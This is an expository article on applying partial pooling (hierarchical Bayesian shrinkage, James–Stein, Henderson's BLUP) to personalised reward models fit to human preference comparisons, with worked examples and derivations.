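# Partial pooling of individual and population reward models

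## Preference data and three ways to pool it

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating a quantity for each member of a group, such as people or schools, when most members have supplied little data. The analyst estimates how much the members really differ, then moves each member's own estimate toward the group average. The fewer observations a member has, the further its estimate moves. In the 2020s researchers began to apply the method to reward models, the functions that score an AI system's answers and that developers fit to human judgments. People disagree about what makes an answer good, which is a reason to give each person their own reward model. But most people judge only a few answers, and a model fit to so few judgments is mostly noise.

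### How comparisons train a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually train a chatbot once it has learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on demonstrations that people wrote. They then collect human comparisons between its answers, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning to earn higher rewards. They collect comparisons because tone, politeness and creativity have no single right answer to copy, and because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The reward model $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number. Developers can also use it without reinforcement learning, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

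Nobody observes rewards directly. In an example that Liu and colleagues use throughout their survey, a person asked whether the chatbot knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, and the reward model learns only from that choice.

The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to rewards. It makes the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

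$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who called the scores "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

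To fit the rewards one has to assume something about their form. The simplest assumption describes each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, say its length and its formality, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The weights $\theta$ are the preference weights: a positive weight on formality means that formality raises the reward. Let $d_j$ stand for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one in comparison $j$. Fitting then amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, which means choosing the $\theta$ that maximises the log-likelihood

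$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_j \log \sigma\big(\theta^\top d_j\big)$$

Each comparison moves the weights in the direction $d_j$, in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\theta^\top d_j)$, so a choice that the current weights already predicted with 95% confidence moves them much less than a surprising one. A comparison between two answers with identical features has $d_j = 0$ and doesn't change the weights.

An amount added to both rewards cancels out, so a generous judge and a strict one leave the same record as long as they order the answers alike. In practice, the features come from a language model's internal representation of the prompt and the answer, which for a model such as LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. One weight for each is far too many to learn from one person's data. Methods for personal reward models therefore first learn a handful of features from everybody's data, then fit a short list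 of weights for each person.

### Who judged what

The likelihood above does not include who made the choice, and most preference datasets don't record it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list missing annotator identifiers among the gaps in existing datasets. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset, for example, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not break them down by annotator. Recording identifiers takes little extra work. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, say that collectors already used this information to produce the data, and their method needs no other additional data to fit a reward for each person.

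Two public datasets do record it. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023, about any subject they liked or, in some conversations, about their values or a controversial topic. In the first turn, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two replies per turn. Scores can be converted into comparisons, but not the reverse. Every score carries a pseudonymous identifier and a link to a survey of the participant's background and stated values. Of the 1,500 recruits, 1,396 held conversations, averaging 5.7 each, and they gave 68,371 scores in total. Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues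 (2026) brought back 530 of them and collected another 67,821 judgments linked to the original profiles.

Community Alignment is larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At each turn the annotator picked the best of four answers. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so one can compare how different people responded to the same choice. The 15,000 participants some accounts attribute to Community Alignment took part in a separate survey in the same paper, in which the polling firm YouGov showed hand-picked answers to nationally representative samples.

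Zhang and colleagues put the median at 19 comparisons per person in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. These counts depend on what one calls a comparison. When a person picks one answer out of four, an analyst can treat that choice as three pairs, the winner against each loser. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use pairs in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, and report a median of 225 for their sample of 200 English-language Community Alignment users, who all have at least 50 usable pairs. But the three pairs from one choice are not independent judgments, and a likelihood that treats them as independent overstates how much information a person's data contains. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options, avoids this by giving the choice a single term, the winner's $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four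 answers.

A comparison also reveals very little about how much a person cares about a feature when the two answers hardly differ on it. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models and found that 60–80% of the sets contained no answer on the traditional side, or none on the survival side, of two standard dimensions of human values. No number of judgments on such sets would identify people who wanted the missing kind of answer. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore prompted a single model to write several answers that represent diverse values. In PRISM, the problem is worst after the first turn, when both replies come from the same model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues observe that these replies are more alike and receive closer scores.

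Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population of users. More judgments per rater shrink only the part of the bound that comes from variation within a person. Reducing the part that comes from differences between people requires more raters. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every rater gives one judgment, so a dataset that is ideal for learning about users in general can be useless for learning about any one of them.

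### Two people who disagree

Suppose answers differ only in formality, and every comparison is between a formal answer and a casual one. A positive weight means that a person prefers formal answers. Ben has made 200 comparisons and chosen the formal answer 150 times. Ana has made 3 and chosen the casual answer twice.

With *no pooling*, the analyst fits each person separately, and the best estimate is the log odds of the formal answer in that person's own choices: $\ln(150/50) = 1.10$ for Ben and $\ln(1/2) = -0.69$ for Ana. Ben's estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of 69% to 81% for his chance of choosing the formal answer. Ana's has a standard error of about 1.22, and her interval runs from 4% to 85%. If Ana had exactly Ben's taste, she would still choose the casual answer at least twice in three tries 16% of the time. Had she chosen it all three times,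 her estimate would be minus infinity, and the reward model would predict that she never prefers a formal answer. Sharing the features across people does not fix this. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that existing methods learn the features from everybody but estimate each person's weights in isolation, which is still no pooling for the weights.

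With *complete pooling*, the analyst fits one weight, $\ln(151/52) = 1.07$, to all 203 choices, and the model predicts that both people will choose the formal answer 74% of the time. This fits Ben well because nearly all the data are his, but it assigns his taste to Ana. If her true weight is negative, the model picks the wrong answer for her every time. A case like this, where a person's preferred answer differs from the one the population model would choose, is a reversal. If Ana and Ben had given equally many judgments and had equally strong but opposite preferences, the pooled weight would be zero, which Lee and colleagues describe as failing to satisfy either user.

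Adding more judges does not remove the difficulty. Barreto and colleagues imagine an audience of which 51% prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the first answer leaves 49% of people unhappy, and one that mixes the two in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. Pooled choices can also form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. In PRISM, the most popular model for the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice in the opening turn. This suggests that people disagree, but the figure mixes differences in taste with differences in prompts and noise, so it does not measure how much.

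*Partial pooling* requires information about how formality weights vary across people in general, which Ana's and Ben's data alone cannot provide. If data from many other users show that the weights average 0.5 with a variance of 1, Ben's most probable weight is 1.08 and Ana's is 0.

| | Ana, 3 judgments | Ben, 200 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −0.69 (33% formal) | 1.10 (75% formal) |
| Complete pooling | 1.07 (74% formal) | 1.07 (74% formal) |
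| Partial pooling | 0.00 (50% formal) | 1.08 (75% formal) |

Ben's estimate has hardly moved. Ana's has moved more than halfway to the average, and an even chance that she picks the formal answer seems a fair summary of what we can know about her, since most people lean formal and her three choices lean casual. If all three of her choices had been casual, partial pooling would have given her an estimate of −0.58, whereas her data alone would have given minus infinity. Partial pooling also introduces bias. If Ana really does dislike formal answers, the pull toward 0.5 moves her estimate away from the truth, and only more judgments from her will correct it.

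Partial pooling is much older than chatbots. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, when estimating the means of three or more normal distributions at once, another estimator can have lower expected total squared error than each group's own average. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained the result as the effect of a prior estimated from the data, and made it famous with baseball batting averages. Charles Henderson had reached much the same arithmetic in animal breeding, where from about 1950 he developed ways to predict the genetic merit of dairy cattle from uneven milk records. In the 1990s marketing researchers used the idea to estimate the tastes of shoppers who had each made few purchases. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), which comes out of that tradition, claims that every method for estimating individual preferences from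 such sparse records is a form of shrinkage toward something shared. Among reward models, *PEBS* (2026) calls partial pooling "the classical fix" for a model that fits the average rater and therefore no individual rater.

### The model in three lines

The hierarchical model behind the last row of the table has one line for the population, one for the person and one for the choice:

$$
\begin{aligned}
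\text{population:} \quad & \delta_u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma) \\
\text{person:} \quad & \theta_u = \mu + \delta_u \\
\text{choice:} \quad & P(u \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_u^\top d\big), \quad d = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta_u$ holds person $u$'s preference weights. The population mean $\mu$ is shared by everyone, and the personal deviation $\delta_u$, also called a random effect, is the difference $\theta_u - \mu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much true preferences differ between people. With a single feature it reduces to one number, the between-person variance $\tau^2$, which was 1 in the example. The distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$ is the population prior, the starting belief about a person who has not judged anything yet.

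The three regimes correspond to three settings of $\Sigma$. When $\Sigma$ is zero, nobody can deviate from $\mu$ and pooling is complete. As $\Sigma$ grows without limit, the prior stops constraining anyone and each person is estimated separately. Partial pooling uses values in between and estimates $\Sigma$ from the data. How far a person's estimate shrinks toward $\mu$ depends on $\tau^2$ and on the sampling variance $s_u^2$, the error in that person's own estimate that comes from having few and noisy judgments. The sampling variance was about 1.5 for Ana and 0.027 for Ben. The shrinkage weight $w_u$ is the share of the final estimate that comes from the person's own data, about 0.42 for Ana and 0.97 for Ben.

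Eldagla and colleagues make the same split into a population term and a personal deviation, but they write $w$ for the preference weights and use a penalty on the size of each deviation instead of the hierarchical model's prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* notes that the hierarchical estimate is equivalent to a penalised regression toward the population mean, in which $\Sigma^{-1}$ sets the strength of the penalty.

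Lee and colleagues and *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which updates a shared prior into separate weights for each simulated persona, instead require a person's weights to be positive and add up to one. Under that rule, nobody can dislike a feature, so representing Ana's taste for casual answers would need a "casual" feature in addition to the "formal" one. Eldagla and colleagues compared methods with and without the positive-weight rule on synthetic users with known and often opposite tastes. With a single learned feature, a method that required positive weights predicted 51% of held-out choices, about chance, while their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. With two features, the positive-weight method also reached 89%.

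## How the shrinkage weight is derived

Ana's shrinkage weight was 0.42 and Ben's was 0.97. These weights are easiest to derive for numerical ratings, such as the scores in PRISM, because a normal model of ratings has an exact solution. For choices between two answers, the same formula is only an approximation, and it gives Ana a weight of 0.40.

### One person's ratings

Suppose that person $u$ rates $n_u$ answers of some kind, say formal ones. Let $\theta_u$ be the average she would settle on if she went on rating formal answers for ever. Each actual rating is $\theta_u$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, because some formal answers are better than others and because people don't rate the same answer identically twice. The average of her ratings, $\bar y_u$, then has a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n_u$. The true averages also vary from person to person, with mean $\mu$ and variance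 $\tau^2$. If both kinds of variation are normal, then

$$\bar y_u \mid \theta_u \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_u,\ \sigma^2/n_u), \qquad \theta_u \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities to get the distribution of $\theta_u$ given her ratings:

$$p(\theta_u \mid \bar y_u) \propto \exp\left\{-\frac{n_u(\bar y_u-\theta_u)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}\exp\left\{-\frac{(\theta_u-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right\}$$

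The exponent is quadratic in $\theta_u$, so the result is again a normal distribution. Its precision, meaning one over its variance, is the sum of the precisions of the two sources, $n_u/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2$. Its mean is the average of $\bar y_u$ and $\mu$, each weighted by its precision:

$$\hat\theta_u = \frac{(n_u/\sigma^2)\,\bar y_u + (1/\tau^2)\,\mu}{n_u/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = w_u \bar y_u + (1-w_u)\mu, \qquad w_u = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_u}$$

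Multiplying the numerator and denominator of $w_u$ by $n_u/\tau^2$ gives $n_u/(n_u + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$. A person's own data therefore get half the weight when $n_u = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. A weight of 0.8 takes four times as many ratings, and a weight of 0.9 takes nine times as many. The population prior counts as much as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra ratings, all equal to $\mu$. Under a normal prior, the weight does not depend on the values of the ratings, so someone with very odd ratings is pulled toward $\mu$ by the same proportion as someone with the same number of ordinary ones.

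Statisticians also use this average outside preference data. Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models* introduces it with radon levels in houses, grouped by county. Fitting each county separately gives an implausibly high level for one county with only two measured houses.

### Four ratings that average 80

Suppose a single rating has a noise standard deviation of 20 points, people's true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 60, and one person's four ratings average 80. The break-even number of ratings is 400/100 = 4, so her ratings get half the weight and the estimate is 70. The posterior variance, $(1-w_u)\tau^2$, is 50, which gives a 95% interval from 56 to 84. Her ratings alone would give an interval from 60 to 100.

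A rater whose four ratings average 80 gets an estimate of 70, ten points lower, because half of her distance from the population mean of 60 is expected to be noise. Across people, averages of four ratings have a variance of 200, of which 100 reflects real differences and 100 is noise. If everyone who averaged 80 gave another four ratings, the new ratings would average about 70.

To compare the three ways of pooling, take an estimate that gives the person's own average any weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It picks up a share $w$ of the noise in her ratings and misses a share $1-w$ of her true deviation from the population mean. Averaged over people, its expected squared error is

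$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\tau^2$$

In the example, the expected squared error is 100 with no pooling ($w=1$) and also with complete pooling ($w=0$). A weight of one half reduces it to 25 + 25 = 50. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to $w$ to zero gives the formula for $w_u$ again. This second derivation uses only the variances, so the weight is the best one for any distributions with those variances. If the distributions are also normal, no other rule of any kind has a lower expected squared error.

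| Ratings | Shrinkage weight | Estimate if they average 80 | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 64 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 76 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 78 | 11 | 100 | 10 |

With one rating per person, the population model is much better than relying on each person's own ratings, and with 36 the opposite is true. Partial pooling beats both simple methods in every row. Compared with the better of the two, it cuts error by half at the break-even number of ratings, by 20% at 1 or 16 ratings, and by 10% at 36. So if everyone has given many times the break-even number of ratings, or a small fraction of it, the better simple method does almost as well as partial pooling.

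The weight need not be exact. If the true $\tau^2$ is 100 and an analyst assumes 50 or 200, the weight at four ratings is one third or two thirds, and the expected error in both cases is 55.6, which is 11% above the minimum. This tolerance matters because in practice analysts have to estimate $\tau^2$ from the same sparse data.

### Unequal and uninformative records

Because the weight depends on $n_u$, shrinkage can change who ranks first. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, found this with blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. They measured how far each city's number of cases exceeded the number expected from its residents' ages. The city with the highest excess, 0.293, had a standard error of 0.304, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 0.035. The next city had an excess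 of 0.214 and a standard error of 0.039, and its estimate of 0.192 became the highest. Ranking people by their raw averages carries the same risk, since those with the fewest ratings tend to appear at both ends of the list.

The number of ratings isn't all that counts. In *PEBS*, the quantity to shrink is the slope of a regression of one PRISM participant's scores on the rewards that a shared model gives to the same answers. Its sampling variance is

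$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_u\,\mathrm{Var}_u(r)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_u(r)$ is the variance of the rewards among the answers that this participant scored. Thirty scores on answers of nearly equal reward can leave the slope as uncertain as five scores on varied ones, and the formula then shrinks it as strongly. A weight on any feature behaves the same way.

### Several features at once

With several features, $\theta_u$ is a vector and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\tau^2$. Let $\Phi_u$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the answers that person $u$ rated, and $y_u$ the list of her ratings. If she has rated enough varied answers, ordinary least squares gives an estimate $\hat\theta_u^{\text{own}}$ from her data alone, with sampling covariance $S_u = \sigma^2(\Phi_u^\top\Phi_u)^{-1}$. The posterior mean has the same form as before, with a matrix in place of the weight:

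$$\hat\theta_u = \mu + W_u\big(\hat\theta_u^{\text{own}} - \mu\big), \qquad W_u = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + S_u)^{-1}$$

If she has rated fewer answers than there are features, least squares has no unique solution, but the posterior mean still exists:

$$\hat\theta_u = \left(\frac{\Phi_u^\top\Phi_u}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{\Phi_u^\top y_u}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

Shrinkage is strongest in the directions where people agree. Suppose that the weights on formality and length each have a variance of 100 across people, with a covariance of 80, so people who like formal answers usually like long ones too. People then differ a lot in how much they want answers that are both formal and long (a variance of 180), but little in how much they want answers that are formal and short (a variance of 20). If the estimates of the two weights from one person's data have independent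 errors, each with a sampling variance of 100, that person's data get a weight of 180/280 = 0.64 in the first direction and 20/120 = 0.17 in the second. Reaching a weight of 0.5 would take nine times as many judgments in the second direction as in the first.

Suppose a person's own ratings put her 20 points above the population mean on formality and exactly at the mean on length. This deviation splits into two parts: 10 points on both features, and 10 on formality with minus 10 on length. Shrinking each part by its own weight and adding the results gives estimates 8.1 points above the mean on formality and 4.8 above it on length. Treating each feature separately would have given 10 and 0. Her ratings show no particular liking for length, but her estimate for it rises because people who like formality as much as she seems to usually like length too. If she is an exception, the correlation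 has made her estimate for length worse.

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, applied the matrix form to a phone app that learns when to suggest that each user go for a walk. They gave the population mean its own normal prior, so that every user's data help to estimate it. They then simulated trials in which half the users benefited from a suggestion in 75% of situations and the other half in 25%. The fully pooled model sent suggestions to the first group 49% of the time and to the second 46%. Partial pooling sent them 59% and 36% of the time, and separate models for each user 65% and 49%. Partial pooling therefore separated the groups best, even though a normal prior was wrong for a population with two distinct groups.

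### Henderson's cattle

So far the population mean has mostly been a known number, and every person has rated comparable answers. Neither holds in a real dataset. One person's average may be high because she happened to see good answers. Henderson faced the same problem with his dairy cattle, since a cow's milk yield depends on the herd she lives in as well as on the bull that fathered her. His solution was to estimate the shared effects and the individual deviations together. Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP is a Good Thing*, sets out Henderson's equations. When the deviations are independent and have equal variances, they reduce to

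$$\begin{pmatrix} X^\top X & X^\top Z \\ Z^\top X & Z^\top Z + \lambda I \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\hat\beta \\ \hat\delta\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} X^\top y \\ Z^\top y\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $y$ lists all the measurements, $X$ records the shared conditions for each one (herds, or the answers that people rated), and $Z$ records whose measurement it is. The vector $\beta$ holds the shared effects and $\delta$ the individual deviations. Without $\lambda$, these are the ordinary least-squares equations, which do no pooling. The $\lambda$ that Henderson added to the diagonal is the break-even number of judgments.

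Robinson gives an example with nine cows in three herds. Bulls A and B have one daughter each and C has two, all of which yield 110. Bull D has five daughters, spread over all three herds, which all yield 100. Least squares puts A, B and C exactly 10 above D. Robinson then assumes that the variance between bulls is a tenth of the variance among the daughters of one bull, so a bull's own data and the population mean get equal weight at ten daughters. Henderson's equations now give A 0.40, B 0.52, C 0.76 and D −1.67. C's daughters yield 4.54 more than their herd's estimated average of 105.46, and multiplying this by the weight for two daughters, 2/(2+10), gives 0.76. C ranks above A and B on identical yields only because it has more daughters. B is slightly higher than A because its daughter shares a herd with two of D's, and that herd has a lower estimated average.

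Henderson derived the equations by maximising the joint density of the data and the deviations under a normal model, and published them in 1950. In 1963 he showed that, even without normality, no other linear unbiased estimate has a smaller mean squared error. Breeders therefore call the method *best linear unbiased prediction*, or BLUP. "Unbiased" has the unusual meaning here that the estimates equal the true deviations on average over the whole population. For a bull with exceptional true merit, the expected estimate is closer to zero than the merit itself, as it was for Ana.

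In 1975 Henderson also derived the covariance matrix of the estimation errors, which accounts for uncertainty about the shared effects. For bull D the error variance is 0.083, in units where the noise variance is 1. The simple formula $(1-w)\tau^2$ understates this as 0.067 because it treats the herd averages as known.

### The James–Stein theorem

All of these results treat the people in the data as draws from a population whose variance the analyst knows. Stein's 1956 result holds for any fixed true values, without assuming that they come from a population. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gave a new proof of that result and an explicit formula for a better estimate.

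In terms of ratings, take $N$ people whose averages are independent, normal and equally precise, with sampling variance $s^2$. Choose a target $m$ before seeing the data, and let $V = \sum_u (\bar y_u - m)^2$ be the total squared distance of the averages from it. The James–Stein estimate is

$$\hat\theta_u = m + \left(1 - \frac{(N-2)\,s^2}{V}\right)(\bar y_u - m)$$

If $N$ is at least 3, the James–Stein estimate has a lower expected squared error, summed over all $N$ people, than the raw averages, whatever the true values and the target are. The raw averages have a total expected error of $Ns^2$. The James–Stein estimate has $2s^2$ if every true value equals the target, and its error rises toward $Ns^2$ as the true values move away from it. James and Stein showed that for one or two people the raw average is *admissible*, which means that no other estimate is at least as good for all true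 values and better for some.

Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a short proof. Take $m=0$ and $s=1$, and write $z_u$ for the observed averages and $\zeta_u$ for the true ones. For any smooth estimate $t(z)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t-\zeta\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-t\rVert^2 - N + 2\sum_u \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial t_u}{\partial z_u}\right]$$

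The derivatives come from an integration by parts, which removes the unknown $\zeta$ from inside the expectations on the right. For the James–Stein estimate, the first term is the expected value of $(N-2)^2/V$, and the derivatives add up to $N - (N-2)^2/V$. The total is

$$N - (N-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}[1/V]$$

which is less than $N$ for three or more people. With two, the constant $N-2$ is zero and the estimate is just the raw average.

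Usually nobody has a good target in advance, so the natural choice is the average of all the people in the data. Estimating the target uses up one dimension, so the theorem holds with $N-3$ in place of $N-2$ and needs at least four people.

Efron and Morris connected the theorem to the hierarchical model. If the true values come from a population with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, each observed average has variance $\tau^2+s^2$ around $m$, and $(N-2)/V$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(\tau^2+s^2)$. The bracket in the James–Stein formula then estimates the shrinkage weight. This is a form of empirical Bayes, since the analyst estimates the prior from the data. Not knowing $\tau^2$ increases the expected error only slightly. In the ratings example, with four ratings each and a known mean of 60, the expected squared error per person is 50 if the analyst knows the variances. By Efron's formula,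 it is 60 if the analyst estimates the weight from ten people, and 51 with a hundred. When $V$ is very small, the bracket is negative, and replacing it with zero improves the estimate further.

Equal sampling variances are the least realistic condition for preference data, where some people have judged ten times as much as others. Efron and Morris extended the estimator to unequal variances in the toxoplasmosis calculation. James and Stein also covered a common variance that has to be estimated from separate data. They stated a version for non-normal data without proof, but had no explicit formula to recommend for it.

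### Total error and individual error

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, using each player's batting average over his first 45 attempts to predict his average for the rest of the season. The data gave a weight of 0.21 to a player's own record, which implies a break-even point of about 170 attempts, where his record and the group mean get equal weight. On a scale that makes the sampling variances equal, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Roberto Clemente's strong start makes Thurman Munson's poor start count less against him, even though the two men hit independently, because both records go into the estimated mean and spread.

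That is a large gain, and Efron and Morris were answering doubts that the gains would be worthwhile. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods would save no more than ten per cent in practice. The method also at least halved the error in two other examples, the toxoplasmosis rates and a computer simulation. But Efron and Morris had picked all three examples because they expected the method to do well on them, and they wrote that applying it blindly would gain little in most cases.

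The theorem concerns the sum of the errors, so shrinkage can still make individual predictions worse. It did so for three of the 18 players, including Clemente, who began the season at .400, had a shrunken estimate of .290 and went on to hit .346. Efron's chapter reports a thousand simulations with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved all nine ordinary cases, but it raised the outlier's mean squared error from 1.08 to 2.04. In the worst case, the expected error for one member of a group of $N$ can be about $N/4$ times what it would be without shrinkage.

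In the ratings example, the expected error of 50 at four ratings is also an average over people. For someone whose true average is 80, two standard deviations above the mean, partial pooling has an expected error of 125, against 100 for her own ratings alone. A developer who wants the lowest total error across users should accept this, but the user herself has no reason to.

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called *limited translation*, which shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the person's own average. For the baseball players they chose a limit of 0.68 standard errors. This cut the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the theoretical saving. Clemente's estimate became .351, almost exactly right. For the group as a whole, the predictions were somewhat less accurate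 than with full shrinkage but still three times as accurate as the raw averages.

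## The hierarchical Bradley–Terry model

When people choose between answers instead of rating them, the population prior can stay normal, but the likelihood of each judgment is a Bradley–Terry probability, and the product of the prior and these likelihoods has no simple form. The shrinkage weight still applies as an approximation, but the information from each judgment now depends on the preference weights the analyst is trying to learn.

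### The posterior for one person

Suppose that person $u$ has made $n_u$ comparisons, and let $d_j$ again be the features of the answer she chose in comparison $j$ minus those of the answer she rejected. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta_u \mid \text{choices}) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac12(\theta_u-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\theta_u-\mu)\right\}\prod_{j=1}^{n_u}\sigma(\theta_u^\top d_j)$$

The logarithm of the first factor is quadratic in $\theta_u$. Each choice adds a term $-\log(1+e^{-\theta_u^\top d_j})$, which is nearly flat where the weights confidently predict the choice and nearly a straight line where they confidently predict the opposite. The sum of these terms isn't quadratic, so the posterior isn't normal. Normalizing the product of the factors requires integrating it over all values of $\theta_u$, and that integral has no closed form.

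Exact formulas exist for some other priors in narrow cases. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, consider many choices between the same two items and put a uniform prior on the chance of choosing the first. If the first wins $k$ of $N$ choices, the posterior mean of that chance is $(k+1)/(N+2)$. This formula requires every comparison to be the same, so it doesn't apply when the feature differences vary. In that case, the normal prior is no worse than the alternatives. According to Fang and colleagues, the use of the normal prior for Bradley–Terry scores goes back to 1977.

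The posterior mode, the single most probable value of $\theta_u$, is much easier to find than the whole distribution. With one feature, let $x_j$ be the difference in that feature between answers $A$ and $B$, let $p_j = \sigma(\theta_u x_j)$ be the probability of choosing $A$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if she chose $A$ and 0 otherwise. The mode is the value at which the derivative of the log posterior is zero:

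$$\sum_j (y_j - p_j)\,x_j = \frac{\theta_u-\mu}{\tau^2}$$

The left side measures how far her choices depart from what the weight $\theta_u$ predicts. The right side is the pull of the prior, which grows as $\theta_u$ moves away from $\mu$.

### How much one comparison tells

Each term $(y_j-p_j)x_j$ is the slope of the log-likelihood for one comparison. At the true weight its average is zero, and its variance is the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much an observation can be expected to tell about a parameter. Since $y_j$ is a coin flip with variance $p_j(1-p_j)$, the information is

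$$I_j = p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j^2$$

Adding this up over a person's comparisons gives $I_u$, and $1/I_u$ approximates the sampling variance of her own estimate. Putting it into the formula for ratings gives

$$w_u \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/I_u} = \frac{I_u}{I_u + 1/\tau^2}$$

The information in Ana's three choices is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.67, which gives her approximate weight of 0.40. With several features, the information in one comparison is the matrix $p_j(1-p_j)\,d_j d_j^\top$, and the weight matrix becomes $W_u \approx (I_u + \Sigma^{-1})^{-1} I_u$.

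The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the two answers are equally likely to win. It falls to 0.09 when one of them wins 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 99%, so about 25 comparisons at 99% give as much information as one between evenly matched answers. Her estimate moves a long way if she picks the answer with a 1% chance of winning, but she rarely does, and the information is an average over both outcomes. The factor $x^2$ is zero when the two answers don't differ on the feature, so her choice then gives no information.

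A wider gap between the answers increases one factor but reduces the other, because it makes the choice more predictable. For someone with a weight of 0.5, information peaks at a gap of 4.8 units, where one answer wins about 92% of the time. A comparison with that gap gives over seven times as much information as one with a gap of 1 unit.

One choice also gives less information than one rating would. The Bradley–Terry model follows from assuming that a person feels a value for each answer, equal to its reward plus random noise from a particular distribution, and picks the answer with the higher value. If she could report the exact difference between the two felt values, each report would carry information of $x^2/3$, however strong her preference. A choice reveals only the sign of that difference, which keeps at most three quarters of the information, and only 14% when she picks one answer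 95% of the time. Real ratings are less informative than this ideal report because people use a 100-point slider in different ways.

Liu and colleagues describe how researchers use the information formula to decide which comparisons to ask for. In one approach, they pick the batch of comparisons whose summed information matrices have the largest determinant. The formula requires $p$, which depends on the unknown weights. For a new user, the population mean is the natural first guess for these weights. This guess rules out comparisons where nearly everybody prefers the same answer, because the choice would provide almost no information about how that user differs from the rest.

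### A person who likes warm answers

Suppose answers differ only in warmth, and every comparison is between two answers one unit of warmth apart. People's weights on warmth are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. On average, people choose the warmer answer 62% of the time. For the middle 95% of people, the chance of choosing it is between 38% and 81%, and about one person in six prefers cooler answers.

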